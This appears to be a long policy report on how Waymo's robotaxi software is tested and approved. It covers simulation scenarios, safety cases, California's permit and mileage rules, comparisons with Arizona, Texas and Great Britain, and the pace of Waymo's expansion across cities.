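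The test leaves out most scenarios that are very easy or impossible for the model, because both drivers would get the same result. A group of scenarios counts as informative if the model's failure rate changes significantly when its response time is changed. Selecting scenarios this way makes it easier to distinguish a good driver from a slightly worse one. But the scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur on the road, so the scores can't be converted into a crash rate.

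All this depends on the simulator. For each new driverless operation, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a test track with the same software, using soft pedestrian and cyclist mannequins that the car can safely hit. The simulator must predict at least as many collisions as occur on the track. This helps guard against an overly optimistic simulator, but tests with mannequins can't confirm its predictions for high-speed encounters between two cars.

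The test also leaves out failed sensors, conflicts the robotaxi starts, and later collisions caused by its evasive maneuvers. Waymo assigns sensor failures to other parts of its procedure. If the car swerves around a pedestrian into the next lane and another vehicle hits it there, that crash doesn't count. Kusano and colleagues exclude such collisions because including them would require predicting what other drivers would do.

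### Safety cases and UL 4600

A safety case is a written argument that tries to explain why separate tests, taken together, are enough. Older industries often adopted safety cases after disasters, such as the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea. UL 4600, a standard from Underwriters Laboratories and the safety company Edge Case Research, applies the idea to automated vehicles. It calls for a structured argument from the developer, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A case for sunny Phoenix suburbs would therefore not cover San Francisco in fog.

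UL 4600 lists topics that the safety case must at least consider, but lets the developer choose its engineering methods and the format of the case. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate, so a company can follow it carefully while choosing its own definition of "acceptably safe".

*Risk Management Core* (2023) separates two parts of a safety case. The primary argument connects the test results to the claim that the system is safe, and the confidence argument gives reasons to trust that connection. For the collision-avoidance test, the primary argument might be that the software matched an attentive human in every group. The confidence argument would have to explain why the scenarios are representative and why the simulator's results can be trusted.

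Waymo builds its case in a similar way. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) requires two claims to support each acceptance criterion, that the criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the system meets it. Staff write the argument in a table with columns for context, evidence, limitations and counter-arguments. For the collision-avoidance test, they could note under limitations that the test omits sensor failures, and explain under counter-arguments why Waymo didn't choose a faster model human.

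The last two columns address a known weakness of safety cases. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2020 that they encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to prove a system safe tend to collect evidence that supports them. They may also write the case to justify important decisions already made. Waymo was still developing its formal safety case in March 2023, although its public driverless service near Phoenix began in 2020. Favarò and colleagues reply that the case documents methods Waymo had already used for years. That is a fair defence of the methods, but the first passengers still rode before Waymo had completed the kind of argument that UL 4600 describes.

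Even a finished safety case may reflect its writers' skill more than the car's safety. Favarò and colleagues themselves write that "well-made arguments do not imply a good ADS" (automated driving system).

### Who checks the company's judgement

Waymo sets the thresholds, chooses the scenarios and judges the results. Its own papers show how much each of these choices matters.

In the worked example, adding 0.3 seconds to the model human's response time reversed the ranking of two drivers. Kusano and colleagues report that Waymo keeps tightening its targets towards those set for full-scale service, so early driverless cars have to meet less strict targets than later ones. This is defensible if the early fleet is small, because total harm depends on both mileage and crash rate. But a pedestrian who encounters an early car faces a higher risk than one who encounters a later car, regardless of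 the fleet's size.

The choice of scenarios matters because engineers can't test a danger they haven't imagined. Waymo checked its library for San Francisco and downtown Phoenix against 419 simulated collisions. Each followed a takeover by a safety driver and involved the robotaxi responding to someone else. The library had no match for 106 of them, or 25 percent, including 46 in which a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in an unfamiliar way. Waymo added scenarios to cover the gaps. Kusano and colleagues emphasise that the library already covered most events, but a quarter is a large share to miss after a systematic search, and the check could find only gaps that safety drivers had encountered.

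The results can also require interpretation. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new release had more simulated collisions than the previous version. Engineers found that the new release braked earlier and harder where the old software had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. The new release had only one more collision than the model human and still met the target, so Waymo made no further changes. The explanation is plausible, since passing close to a pedestrian is poor driving. But a company eager to launch could also find a plausible explanation for a real decline in performance, and an outsider would need the simulations to tell the difference.

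There is no formula for combining the twelve criteria either. In 2023 Favarò and colleagues wrote that missing a target delays approval. In 2025 Favarò and colleagues added that no criterion takes priority over the others, and that a single failing indicator rarely makes the overall risk unreasonable. They also say that single events have blocked releases. Neither paper makes clear whether the board may approve a release that misses a target.

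Waymo separates some of these roles. The safety experts who write its case did not develop or run the tests. The people who did that work check that the case describes their methods correctly, and another reviewer looks for bias. All of them work inside the company, though. They may well catch an error in a calculation, but they are in a weaker position to tell executives that the company's idea of acceptable risk is wrong.

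An outside audit could help, depending on what it covered. An auditor could establish from records whether Waymo followed its own procedure, but would need access to the software and the track data to check whether the simulator is accurate. Even a perfect audit of the procedure would not settle whether the permitted risk is low enough. A United Nations group that develops vehicle rules has proposed a framework for auditors to assess how far they can trust a developer's simulations. Such an assessment would be more informative than a check of records, because most of the collision-avoidance evidence comes from simulation.

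The main argument for outside approval is that the company gains from an early launch, while people who never chose to ride in its cars share the risk. Waymo's Safety Board includes product executives, who have reason to want the launch to go ahead. Uber also judged its own risks before the Tempe crash, and the NTSB found both its risk assessment and Arizona's oversight inadequate.

In 2021 Waymo told the US Department of Transportation that regulation should instead begin with manufacturers certifying their own detailed safety cases. The strongest practical argument for this is that no agency has recordings, simulators or staff comparable to the manufacturers'. Waymo aims to finish a collision-avoidance evaluation within several weeks of choosing a software version. If an agency had to repeat that work, it could delay urgent repairs as well as risky expansions. Waymo also argued in 2020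 that it can monitor its own fleet and take it off the road, whereas a carmaker gives up that control when it sells a car.

Regulators would struggle to set the thresholds too. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) follows a United Nations assessment method but does not settle how to turn a standard such as competent driving into numbers for many different scenarios. In Europe, the numbers would also have to reflect different national driving cultures. Waymo (2025) says the industry has no consensus on how to build the case that a system is ready.

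These are good reasons not to make an agency repeat every simulation, but much weaker reasons to withhold the targets and results from it. An agency without a simulator can still ask why a threshold is where it is, or why a quarter of the reviewed collisions had no match in the library. Waymo still publishes much less than an outsider would need.

| Part of the procedure | What Waymo's papers contain | What an outsider would still need |
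|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criteria | All twelve, with a description of each | The numerical targets |
| Model human | How it responds, and its general form | The response-time settings used for approval |
| Scenarios | The number, the method of selection and some examples | The full library, which Waymo calls proprietary |
| Collision-avoidance results | A pass for San Francisco and downtown Phoenix | Scores for each group |
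| Safety case | Its structure and the review process | The case itself, with its evidence |
| Release decisions | Who decides and what limits they can impose | The reasons and mileage caps for each release |

Outsiders can therefore criticise the design of the procedure, but they can't reproduce a decision to remove the safety driver. They could check part of that decision later if Waymo gave a regulator its targets and predicted crash rates before each launch. The regulator could then compare the predictions with actual crash rates, and Waymo could keep its scenario library private. This would take little extra work because the Safety Board already approves the targets in advance.

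## Permits that require evidence before each step

California is the only American state that makes a company drive a set number of test miles before it can remove the safety driver, according to Sidley. The state's DMV issues three permits, and a company can get each one only after the DMV has accepted the specific evidence required for it. The DMV adopted the current rules on 28 April 2026 and summarised them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

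| Permit | Who may ride | Miles needed first, light vehicles | Miles needed first, vehicles over 10,000 pounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Staff and the public, free of charge | None | None |
| Testing without a driver | Staff and the public, free of charge | 50,000 with a safety driver | 500,000 with a safety driver |
| Driverless deployment | Paying passengers, if the utilities commission also agrees | 50,000 more without a driver | 500,000 more without a driver |

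The heavier class consists mostly of freight trucks, which California previously required a human to drive. Vehicles in this class may not carry the public, except for some small buses.

To get even the first permit, a company must have tested its cars in controlled conditions that resemble the roads it wants to use, and must show that it can pay $5 million in damages. Its safety drivers need training and a clean record, with no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years. Drivers are supposed to pay attention, but the rules do not require the company to check that they do, with a camera or otherwise, which is strange eight years after Uber's fatal crash in Tempe.

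### Which miles count

A qualifying mile is one that the software drives on a public road under the right California permit. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to spread these miles "throughout the operational design domain". Simulated, test-track and manually driven miles do not count. Truck developers can count up to 400,000 miles from other states toward their required 500,000 if they file the same reports on them, but the rules do not allow this for robotaxi companies.

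A company with fifty cars that each drive 100 miles a day can complete the required 50,000 miles in ten days. The rules do not specify how many of those miles must be driven at night or on difficult streets, and the company may change its software along the way. Applicants must report their crashes, hard braking, and system failures or immobilised cars over the past year, but no set number of these incidents blocks an application.

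Driving 50,000 miles provides almost no evidence about fatal crashes, but it can reveal frequent problems. A car that gets stuck once every 2,000 miles would get stuck about 25 times over that distance. Driverless miles are more informative than supervised ones because a safety driver can simply drive a stuck car away, whereas a driverless test shows how long the car blocks the street and whether remote staff can free it. Companies must report how long each car was immobilised and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks.

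The mileage minimum therefore mainly ensures that a company has actually operated on local streets. It excludes companies that have only simulation results and gives the DMV some data to review.

### What the DMV sees of the safety case

The DMV has to base most of its judgement on the safety case. Companies must describe theirs in every application, including the first, and cover 14 subjects that the DMV lists, such as cybersecurity, maintenance and misuse by passengers. For some subjects, the company must supply facts that a reviewer can check, such as the average and maximum delay in the connection between the car and a remote assistant. For others, such as incident investigation, it only has to describe its process.

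Companies complained that California required more than the UL 4600 standard does, but the DMV rejected the complaint, according to the law firm Covington. The DMV did concede that a company need only describe how its evidence supports its case, because the evidence itself "may be highly technical and voluminous". Reviewers therefore start from the company's own account of its tests. They can ask for more and consult outside experts, so the rigor of the review depends largely on how closely they question that account.

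California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to do enough testing before deployment to satisfy the DMV that its system "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of a crash, injury or death. Covington notes that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk." The 14 subjects also don't include numerical safety targets or predicted crash rates, though the DMV could demand both under its general power to request information.

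### Changes that need a new application

A permit covers particular roads, hours and cars. A company must apply again if it wants to make any of seven changes:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road, such as freeways
- a top speed more than 15 mph higher
- a new geographic area
- different days or hours
- the removal of a restriction, such as a ban on driving in fog
- a new make or model of vehicle

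Each application needs an updated safety case and at least 25,000 test miles, or 250,000 for heavy vehicles. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, objected to the larger figure during the consultation. It also said some of the triggers for an application seemed arbitrary, including a change of hours, a new vehicle model or the addition of "a few local roads".

The complaint is fair about a few local roads but much weaker about night driving or a new vehicle model. A car that has driven only by day has not encountered drunk pedestrians at closing time, and a new model may brake differently or carry its sensors at a different height. The miles are also a small burden for a robotaxi company, since the same fifty cars would cover 25,000 in five days. Preparing the documents and waiting for a decision probably take longer. The DMV has deadlines for checking whether an application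 is complete, but none for deciding whether a driverless test is safe enough.

The list omits two important changes, fleet growth and new software. A company with a deployment permit can grow from 100 cars to 1,000 without driving more test miles, and it can release new software without applying again. Waymo's internal procedure is stricter on paper, because its Safety Board must approve new software and can cap the fleet's mileage. A state agency could hardly review every software release, some of which are urgent repairs. Fleet size would be easy to add to the list, and it matters because a fault that strands one car a week in a fleet of 100 could strand ten in a fleet of 1,000.

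### Fire engines and traffic stops

The emergency rules are the most specific in the package. They took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. Companies must run a phone line for police, firefighters and dispatchers and answer it within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know what the car is doing and be able to immobilise it or get it moved. A firefighter beside the car must be able to reach the same staff within 30 seconds through a voice link in the vehicle.

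Emergency officials can also send an electronic order closing an area to a company's cars, such as the area around a burning building. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or stay away. The time limit applies only to that instruction, so a car stuck behind a hose could still be there much later.

Anyone can check whether an applicant meets these requirements by calling the number and timing the answer, but the applicant only has to certify that it does. The DMV would learn more by making a few unannounced test calls on a busy night, when several cars need help at once.

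On the same date, police gained the power to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company operating the car must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. Before this change, in September 2025, officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw a driverless car make an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*.

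The regulation sets no fine for these notices, although people often call them tickets. A fine of a few hundred dollars would hardly matter to Alphabet or Amazon. The notices are more useful as evidence, because they come from officers rather than the company. Ten officers in different towns might each see one illegal U-turn and consider it minor, but the DMV would have all ten notices and could ask the company about its software.

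### Restrictions short of a ban

Before 2026, the DMV's formal options after a bad incident were largely limited to leaving a permit alone or suspending it. It had to negotiate anything milder than a suspension, as it did over Cruise's fleet in August 2023. The new rules let it order limits such as a smaller fleet, shorter hours or the return of a test driver. Waymo's freeway ban was one such limit.

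The intermediate steps should make the DMV more willing to act. If the only formal sanction is to stop a whole service, an official needs very strong evidence to use it and may wait until someone is injured. Barring a company's cars from freeways after some have entered construction zones requires less certainty and costs the company less.

The DMV can act against a permit on broad grounds. For a driverless test permit, these include driving outside the approved domain, failing to answer a request for information, and anything that leads the DMV to find an unreasonable risk. A company can also lose a deployment permit for giving the DMV incorrect or misleading information. This matters because much of the process depends on the company's own account, as the DMV found with Cruise in 2023.

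Normally the DMV must give 15 days' notice before it suspends a testing permit and 30 days before it suspends or restricts a deployment permit. It can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard", which means a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. It can also immediately suspend deployed vehicles that are subject to an open federal recall of their driving software. That could include every car in a robotaxi fleet, because they generally run the same software. To get a restriction lifted, the company must send data showing how it has dealt with the problem. Requesting a hearing does not pause an immediate order.

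### The utilities commission's permits

A company with the DMV's approval still needs a passenger permit from the utilities commission (CPUC). According to Covington, the 2026 rules did not change the commission's requirements. The commission relies mainly on the DMV to judge the driving and concentrates on the service. An applicant for driverless rides must file a passenger safety plan explaining how it will protect riders and communicate with them without a driver. Companies then file quarterly data on where trips begin and end, the miles driven with and without passengers, wheelchair-accessible rides, service to disadvantaged communities, and the energy the cars use. These data can show whether a company neglects poorer districts or how much traffic its empty cars add, but they are little help in estimating the risk of a crash.

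The second approval takes time, almost nine months for Waymo's larger territory, but it lets cities, unions and disability groups file objections. Commissioners vote in public on the most disputed applications, as they did in August 2023 when they allowed Cruise and Waymo to expand paid service in San Francisco.

### Arizona, Texas and Great Britain

Arizona relies mainly on companies' written assurances and does not require them to submit test results. Under a 2021 law, a company that wants to run driverless cars must send the state's transportation department a plan for dealing with police and firefighters. It must also state in writing that its cars meet federal standards or have an exemption, can obey traffic law, and can reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails. To charge fares, it needs the kind of permit the state gives ride-hailing companies.

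Texas long required even less. Its 2017 law allowed driverless cars without a special permit if they had insurance and a data recorder and could obey traffic law. A 2025 law, which the state began to enforce in May 2026, requires commercial operators to get authorisation from the Texas DMV. Applicants submit written statements much like those Arizona requires, along with a plan for emergency crews. The state gets little additional evidence before launch, but it can now revoke an operator's authorisation.

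Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. The government authorises the vehicle and holds a named company responsible for how it drives. A driverless service also needs a licensed operator, and the company can apply for a separate permit to carry passengers. Withholding safety information from the regulator, or giving it false information, can be a crime. The government planned to allow pilot services from spring 2026 and to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027, so it still has to do the hard work of turning "careful and competent" into a test.

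| Place | Evidence required before driverless service | Who judges it | Who can withdraw permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, driving | Test miles, incident data and a described safety case | California DMV | California DMV |
| California, passengers | Passenger safety plan and a DMV permit | CPUC | CPUC |
| Arizona | Written statement and a plan for police and firefighters | The company; the state receives the documents | State authorities; the governor suspended Uber's testing in March 2018 |
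| Texas | Written statements and a plan for emergency crews | The company; the Texas DMV checks the application | Texas DMV |
| Great Britain, full system | Evidence that the vehicle meets the national safety test | Government, plus local authorities for taxi-like services | Government |

### The cost of waiting

The main argument against strict permit requirements is that they delay a technology that may be safer than human drivers. The harm from a delay depends on how many cars it affects. Suppose driverless cars have three fewer injury crashes per million miles than the drivers they replace, each car covers 100 miles a day, and approval takes nine months. Delaying 20 cars would mean 540,000 fewer driverless miles and one or two more injury crashes, while delaying 2,000 cars would mean 54 million fewer driverless miles and about 160 more injury crashes.

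If the cars turn out to be worse than human drivers by the same margin, the delay prevents those crashes instead. When a company first removes the driver, nobody knows whether the cars will be safer or more dangerous than human drivers. Waiting does little harm then because the fleet is small, but it does much more years later, when the company has a long record. Permit requirements should therefore be strictest at the beginning and become quicker to meet as driverless evidence accumulates. California's requirements do this only in part. A company that adds a new area needs half the original test mileage, whether it has driven 100,000 driverless miles or 100 million.

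Strict states also cannot control where a company begins. Tesla runs driverless cars in Texas and Florida while keeping a driver at the wheel in the Bay Area. The most permissive states therefore decide how little evidence a company needs before it first puts driverless cars on public roads in the United States. California's permit requirements still protect people in California. Californians may even benefit from the risks taken in Texas, since companies can repair faults that appear in Austin before the same software reaches San Francisco. Austin residents benefit less because they are exposed to those faults first.

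The proposed SELF-DRIVE Act would create a national rule that stops states from restricting automated vehicles whose manufacturer has developed a safety case, according to Sidley. It would require more of companies in Texas and Arizona than those states do now. In California, it could remove the mileage minimum and perhaps the DMV's power to refuse a permit. Without that power, the system's value would depend on whether a federal agency could reject a weak safety case. On the other side, Covington reports that the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, have promised legal action against California's rules.

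### What cities can decide

San Diego officials asked the state for more authority over robotaxis, but California gives cities only advance notice of a company's plans. Before a driverless test, the company must tell local authorities which roads it will use, at what times and with how many cars. The notice before deployment doesn't include the number of cars, so cities don't learn how large the commercial service will be.

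Cities can comment on state rules, but states do not always follow their recommendations. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, told the DMV that the city supported individual permits for remote assistants as well as remote drivers. The final rules require permits only for remote drivers, though assistants must have training and a driving licence.

Local control makes sense in some ways because cities deal with many of the problems robotaxis cause, such as buses stuck behind stopped cars, and city staff know which streets flood or fill with children after school. But Los Angeles County alone contains 88 cities, and if each set its own hours and boundaries, a robotaxi might have to drop its passenger at a municipal border. City councils are also no better equipped than the DMV to judge a simulator, and they may face pressure from taxi drivers or the robotaxi company. In 2017, Texas barred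 its cities from regulating automated vehicles. Great Britain will instead require the local taxi licensing authority's consent before a taxi-like service can get a passenger permit.

Giving each Californian city a veto over the whole service seems excessive, because the quality of the driving doesn't change at a city boundary. Stopping places and temporary closures vary from street to street, and cities already manage both for other traffic. They could set the rules on both for robotaxis while the state judged the driving. To do this well, cities would need regular figures on blocked lanes and on how many robotaxis operate within their boundaries. Companies already tell the DMV where every immobilisation happens and how long it lasts.

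## How Waymo widened its service

In the Phoenix suburbs, Waymo took about three and a half years to go from its first invited riders to a driverless service that anyone could book. In San Diego, the same step took six weeks. State rules can't explain the difference, because Arizona required almost no evidence and California requires more than any other state.

### From Chandler to fifteen areas

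Waymo began as a Google project, and Google's cars started driving around the Phoenix suburb of Chandler in 2016. In April 2017 Waymo invited local families to ride with a safety driver at the wheel. That November it began running some trips with nobody in the driver's seat, though at first an employee rode in the back. It launched a paid service in December 2018, still with safety drivers, and in 2019 began sending some invited riders cars with nobody in them. In October 2020, after a pandemic shutdown of about seven months, Waymo opened the driverless service to everyone in the area.

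In San Francisco, Waymo began carrying invited riders in cars with safety drivers in August 2021. The following March, it announced driverless rides in the city and a larger service area in Phoenix, as Hawkins reported in *Waymo says fully driverless rides are coming to San Francisco*. Employees took the first driverless rides in San Francisco, followed by invited members of the public from November 2022 and everyone from June 2024. Part of that wait was due to regulation, as Waymo could not charge for driverless rides in the city until August 2023. In Los Angeles, Waymo went from its first invited riders to everyone in eight months, from March to November 2024.

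Waymo then added cities several at a time. Quartz (2026) listed eleven cities in July 2026, most in the warm southern states. San Diego, Denver and Tampa followed on 1 September, and Las Vegas brought the total to fifteen. Meanwhile, paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026).

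Waymo added freeways late and has since stopped freeway service twice. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) dates the first California freeway service to November 2025. Waymo stopped it voluntarily in May 2026 because its cars had tried to drive through construction sites. It recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed freeway service in July. In November the DMV imposed its ban, and Waymo withdrew from freeways everywhere. The withdrawal hurts its airport business in particular. Koopman, quoted by WFTV, said that riders can reach San Francisco's airport on ordinary streets, "but it's not a lot of fun."

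Waymo treats airports and freeways as separate steps, even in a city where anyone can already ride. When it opened its Dallas service to everyone in August 2026, it was still testing driverless cars at the Love Field terminals without public riders. It planned driverless tests on the city's freeways as the last step before offering freeway trips to riders.

NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported that the fleet had reached about 4,000 cars by September. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, relays Bloomberg's estimates for each city. The table lists some of these estimates alongside the driverless miles from two editions of Waymo's safety page, one with data through December 2025 and the newest with data through June 2026.

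| Area | Cars, September 2026 | Driverless miles to December 2025 | Driverless miles to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Over 500 | 68.6 million | 92.1 million |
| San Francisco Bay Area | Over 1,200 | 53.5 million | 82.4 million |
| Los Angeles | Over 900 | 37.9 million | 67.1 million |
| Austin | Over 300 | 10.7 million | 21.1 million |
| Atlanta | Over 200 | Not listed | 8.6 million |
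| Total listed | | 170.7 million | 271.3 million |

Waymo passed one million driverless miles in January 2023, according to Waymo (2023). In the four areas that appear in both counts, it drove 92 million miles in the first half of 2026, more than a third of its driverless total there.

Most of the service is still in California. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) analyses state data showing about 357,000 rides a week in September, which could be as much as 70 percent of the national total. The cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state between July and September, but 47.9 percent of those miles were without a rider, up from 41.1 percent in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was preparing new territory. The empty miles matter less for safety evidence than for revenue,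 since an empty car encounters the same cyclists as a full one, although it doesn't test pick-ups and drop-offs.

The California Public Utilities Commission's August 2026 approval covers 18 counties and lets Waymo more than triple its service area around Los Angeles and San Francisco, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (2026). Waymo promised to expand gradually. It then added nearly 250 square miles across five areas in about a week around the start of November, more than its entire Los Angeles service area before that week. Its Bay Area service area reached 350 square miles, KALW reported in *Waymo expands service in South Bay*.

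### Phoenix and San Diego, stage by stage

| Stage | Phoenix suburbs | San Diego |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping and supervised driving | From 2016 | Test visit announced January 2025; launch plan announced November 2025 |
| Nobody in the driver's seat, employees only | From November 2017 | After the announcement of 8 July 2026 |
| First riders from the public | April 2017 with safety drivers; some driverless rides in 2019 | 1 September 2026, driverless |
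| Open to everyone | October 2020 | 14 October 2026 |
| Larger area | Downtown Phoenix, 2022 | North to La Jolla, 3 November 2026 |

Between Phoenix and San Diego, the time from removing the driver to opening the service to everyone shrank more than any other stage. In Phoenix, nearly three years passed between the first trips with an empty driver's seat and the public opening. In San Diego, the employees-only stage lasted at most eight weeks, and Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced the opening to everyone six weeks after the first public riders. The supervised stage is harder to compare. Waymo announced a test visit to San Diego in January 2025, so it may have had up to a year and a half to learn the streets before it removed the driver.

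Eight weeks of local driverless driving can't show much about serious crashes. If fifty cars each drove 100 miles a day for eight weeks, they would cover 280,000 miles. By the rule of three, driving that far without a serious crash would rule out only rates above about 11 per million miles. For serious injuries, Waymo therefore had to rely on its record in other cities. It had 271 million driverless miles to draw on, compared with 65,000 in the Phoenix area from January 2019 to September 2020, just before the service opened to the public there.

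Other cities that started in 2026 served only invited riders for longer. Dallas and Houston began in February and opened to everyone in August. San Antonio began early in the year and opened in October, after the flood and the recall. This invited stage had grown beyond a small trial. Waymo carried nearly 150,000 people in Dallas and over 100,000 in Houston before opening the service to everyone. Herger's table lists about 100 cars in Dallas, so the waiting list also limited demand to what the fleet could serve. The length of this stage may therefore depend on how fast a factory delivers cars, and only partly on what Waymo still wants to learn about the software.

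Waymo also shortened the wait between opening an area to adults and letting teenagers ride alone there. The wait was almost five years in Phoenix, where teenagers began riding alone in the summer of 2025, but only seven weeks in Tampa and San Antonio.

### What carries over from one city to the next

The argument for launching in San Diego is roughly that Waymo's software has had few serious crashes over a very large number of miles elsewhere, and San Diego is not very different, so the software should drive well there too. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) cites the company's record in other cities and adds that it spent months validating the software on local streets and working with emergency crews. The difficult premise is that the cities are alike, because they must be alike in whatever causes crashes, such as road layout, weather, speeds and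 how people drive and walk.

Driving on dry streets in Los Angeles tests much of what a car needs in San Diego, because the signs and traffic laws are the same and people run red lights in both cities. Engineers learn very little from it about driving in snow in Denver.

Experience in a similar city can still leave out the conditions that matter. Waymo had driven more than ten million driverless miles in Austin before floodwater carried off its car in San Antonio, about 80 miles away. Austin also floods, but most of those miles were presumably dry, and the total doesn't show how often the cars had met a flooded road or what they did. Freeway work zones are a similar case, since Waymo began public freeway service in California only in November 2025.

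Averages can also hide a city that does worse than the rest. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Across four markets, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, but in Austin their rate was higher than that of human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo had only just started in Austin by then, so the result may be partly due to chance.

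Waymo launched in San Diego, Denver and Tampa with its newest vehicle and the next generation of its driving system, whereas it had previously relied on converted Jaguars. The new vehicle had been on the road in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix since the spring. But a large part of the 271 million miles came from a car with different sensors and brakes, so some of that evidence has to hold for a new vehicle as well as a new city.

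Driving conditions will vary more as Waymo expands. Its list of planned cities includes Minneapolis, Detroit and Boston, where snow stays on the ground for weeks, and London and Tokyo, where traffic drives on the left.

### Weighting past experience for a new place

Insurers face the same problem with money at stake, because they have to price cover for a new city before the cars have crashed there even once. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, adapts a standard insurance method to Waymo. The method, called credibility weighting, blends a city's own crash rate with the average over all cities:

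estimate = *Z* × own rate + (1 − *Z*) × average rate, where *Z* = *w*/(*w* + *K*)

Here *w* is the number of miles driven in the city, and *K* is the mileage at which the city's own record and the average count equally. For a city with no miles, the estimate is the average. As its miles build up, *Z* approaches 1 and the estimate approaches the city's own record.

Jang used 648 crashes that Waymo reported to NHTSA between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles in four cities. The average was 5.59 crashes per million miles, including minor contacts that were someone else's fault. The published weights imply a *K* of about 56 million miles.

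| City | Miles (millions) | Own rate per million miles | Weight *Z* | Blended estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.455 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.394 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.315 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.115 | 6.12 |

If the cars in a new city crash 12 times per million miles, about twice the average, the estimate is 5.59 before the first mile. After 14 million miles, *Z* is 14/70, or 0.2, and the estimate is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 5.59, or 6.9. After 56 million miles, it is 8.8.

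This estimate changes very slowly. After the first million miles it would be only 5.7, even though a city with the average rate would have only about a 1 in 80 chance of 12 or more crashes over that distance. An insurer can accept the delay, because setting a premium too low for a year only loses money. Someone deciding whether to keep the cars on the road should react much sooner.

The estimate changes slowly because *K*, the ratio of the noise within a city to the real differences between cities, is large. Jang estimates the noise from how much each city's rate varied between quarters and software versions, and it varied a lot. If one counted only random variation, the same four rates would give a *K* of about 0.7 million miles, and 12 crashes in the first million miles would raise the estimate to 9.3. How far to trust the old cities therefore depends on whether one treats a bad quarter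 as noise or as evidence of a city's real rate. The formula doesn't settle that question, and four cities are too few to answer it.

The mileage figures are also uncertain. Jang had to divide the 116 million miles between cities according to their share of all driverless miles up to December 2025, which underestimates the miles in a city where the fleet grew late. This method gives Austin 7.3 million miles for eleven months, but Waymo later counted 10.3 million there in the first half of 2026 alone. If two-thirds of those were driven from January to April, those four months would account for almost all of Jang's figure. Austin's real rate may therefore be close to the average, and the city may appear dangerous mostly because its mileage was underestimated.

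Plain credibility weighting treats every old city as equally relevant to the new one. Jang's main addition is a similarity score between cities, calculated from road layout, junctions, population, land use and past fatal crashes in cells about 460 metres across. A score of 1 means the model treats two cities as identical. Austin and Phoenix score 0.91, and San Francisco and Boston score 0.87. Denver's closest match is Austin, at 0.76.

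In the simplest case, only one old city's crash rate is known, and the similarity score is used as an exponent. Suppose the average is 5 crashes per million miles and the old city has 10, twice the average. If a new city's similarity to the old one is 0.8, the best guess for its rate is 5 × 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or 8.7. If the similarity is 0.2, the best guess is 5 × 2<sup>0.2</sup>, or 5.7, so the old city's bad record has little effect. Knowing the old city's rate removes 64 percent of the variance in the guess (0.8 squared) when the similarity is 0.8, but only 4 percent when it is 0.2.

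The similarity scores make precise the principle that evidence transfers only between places that are alike, but it is unclear whether they measure the right kind of likeness. Jang hid each of the four cities in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. The predictions were very poor when they assumed a single crash rate everywhere. They were much better when cities could differ, but the similarity scores added no detectable improvement. In Jang's simulations, which assume that the scores are right, it takes about twelve cities to show reliably that they beat a simpler measure of distance between cities.

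Jang's forecasts for new cities also need to be read with care. They are around one crash per million miles for Denver, Boston and Miami, far below any rate in the table, but the formula leaves out the effect of the software version. In the fitted model, that effect multiplies the crash rate by about six for the version involved in nearly all the recorded crashes.

More seriously, the scores come from maps, census data and human crashes. Jang acknowledges that they may miss hazards that are harder for software than for people, such as construction zones and emergency vehicles. For example, two cities could score 0.95 even if their road crews place cones differently.

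### Evidence or commercial pressure

Waymo had good reason to shorten the stages as it accumulated evidence. Much of what it learned in Chandler, such as how to pull over for a fire engine or rescue a stuck car, also applied in San Diego. The order of events partly fits this explanation. San Diego, which resembles Los Angeles, moved through the stages quickly. Denver took its first public riders on the same day as San Diego but was not among the cities that opened to everyone on 14 October. Waymo may have wanted to see its cars in snow first, though a shortage of cars would also explain the delay.

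Waymo has also accepted commercial losses. Its freeway pause lasted more than two months, and Hubbard calculates that weekly rides in California were about 9 percent lower in July and August than in June.

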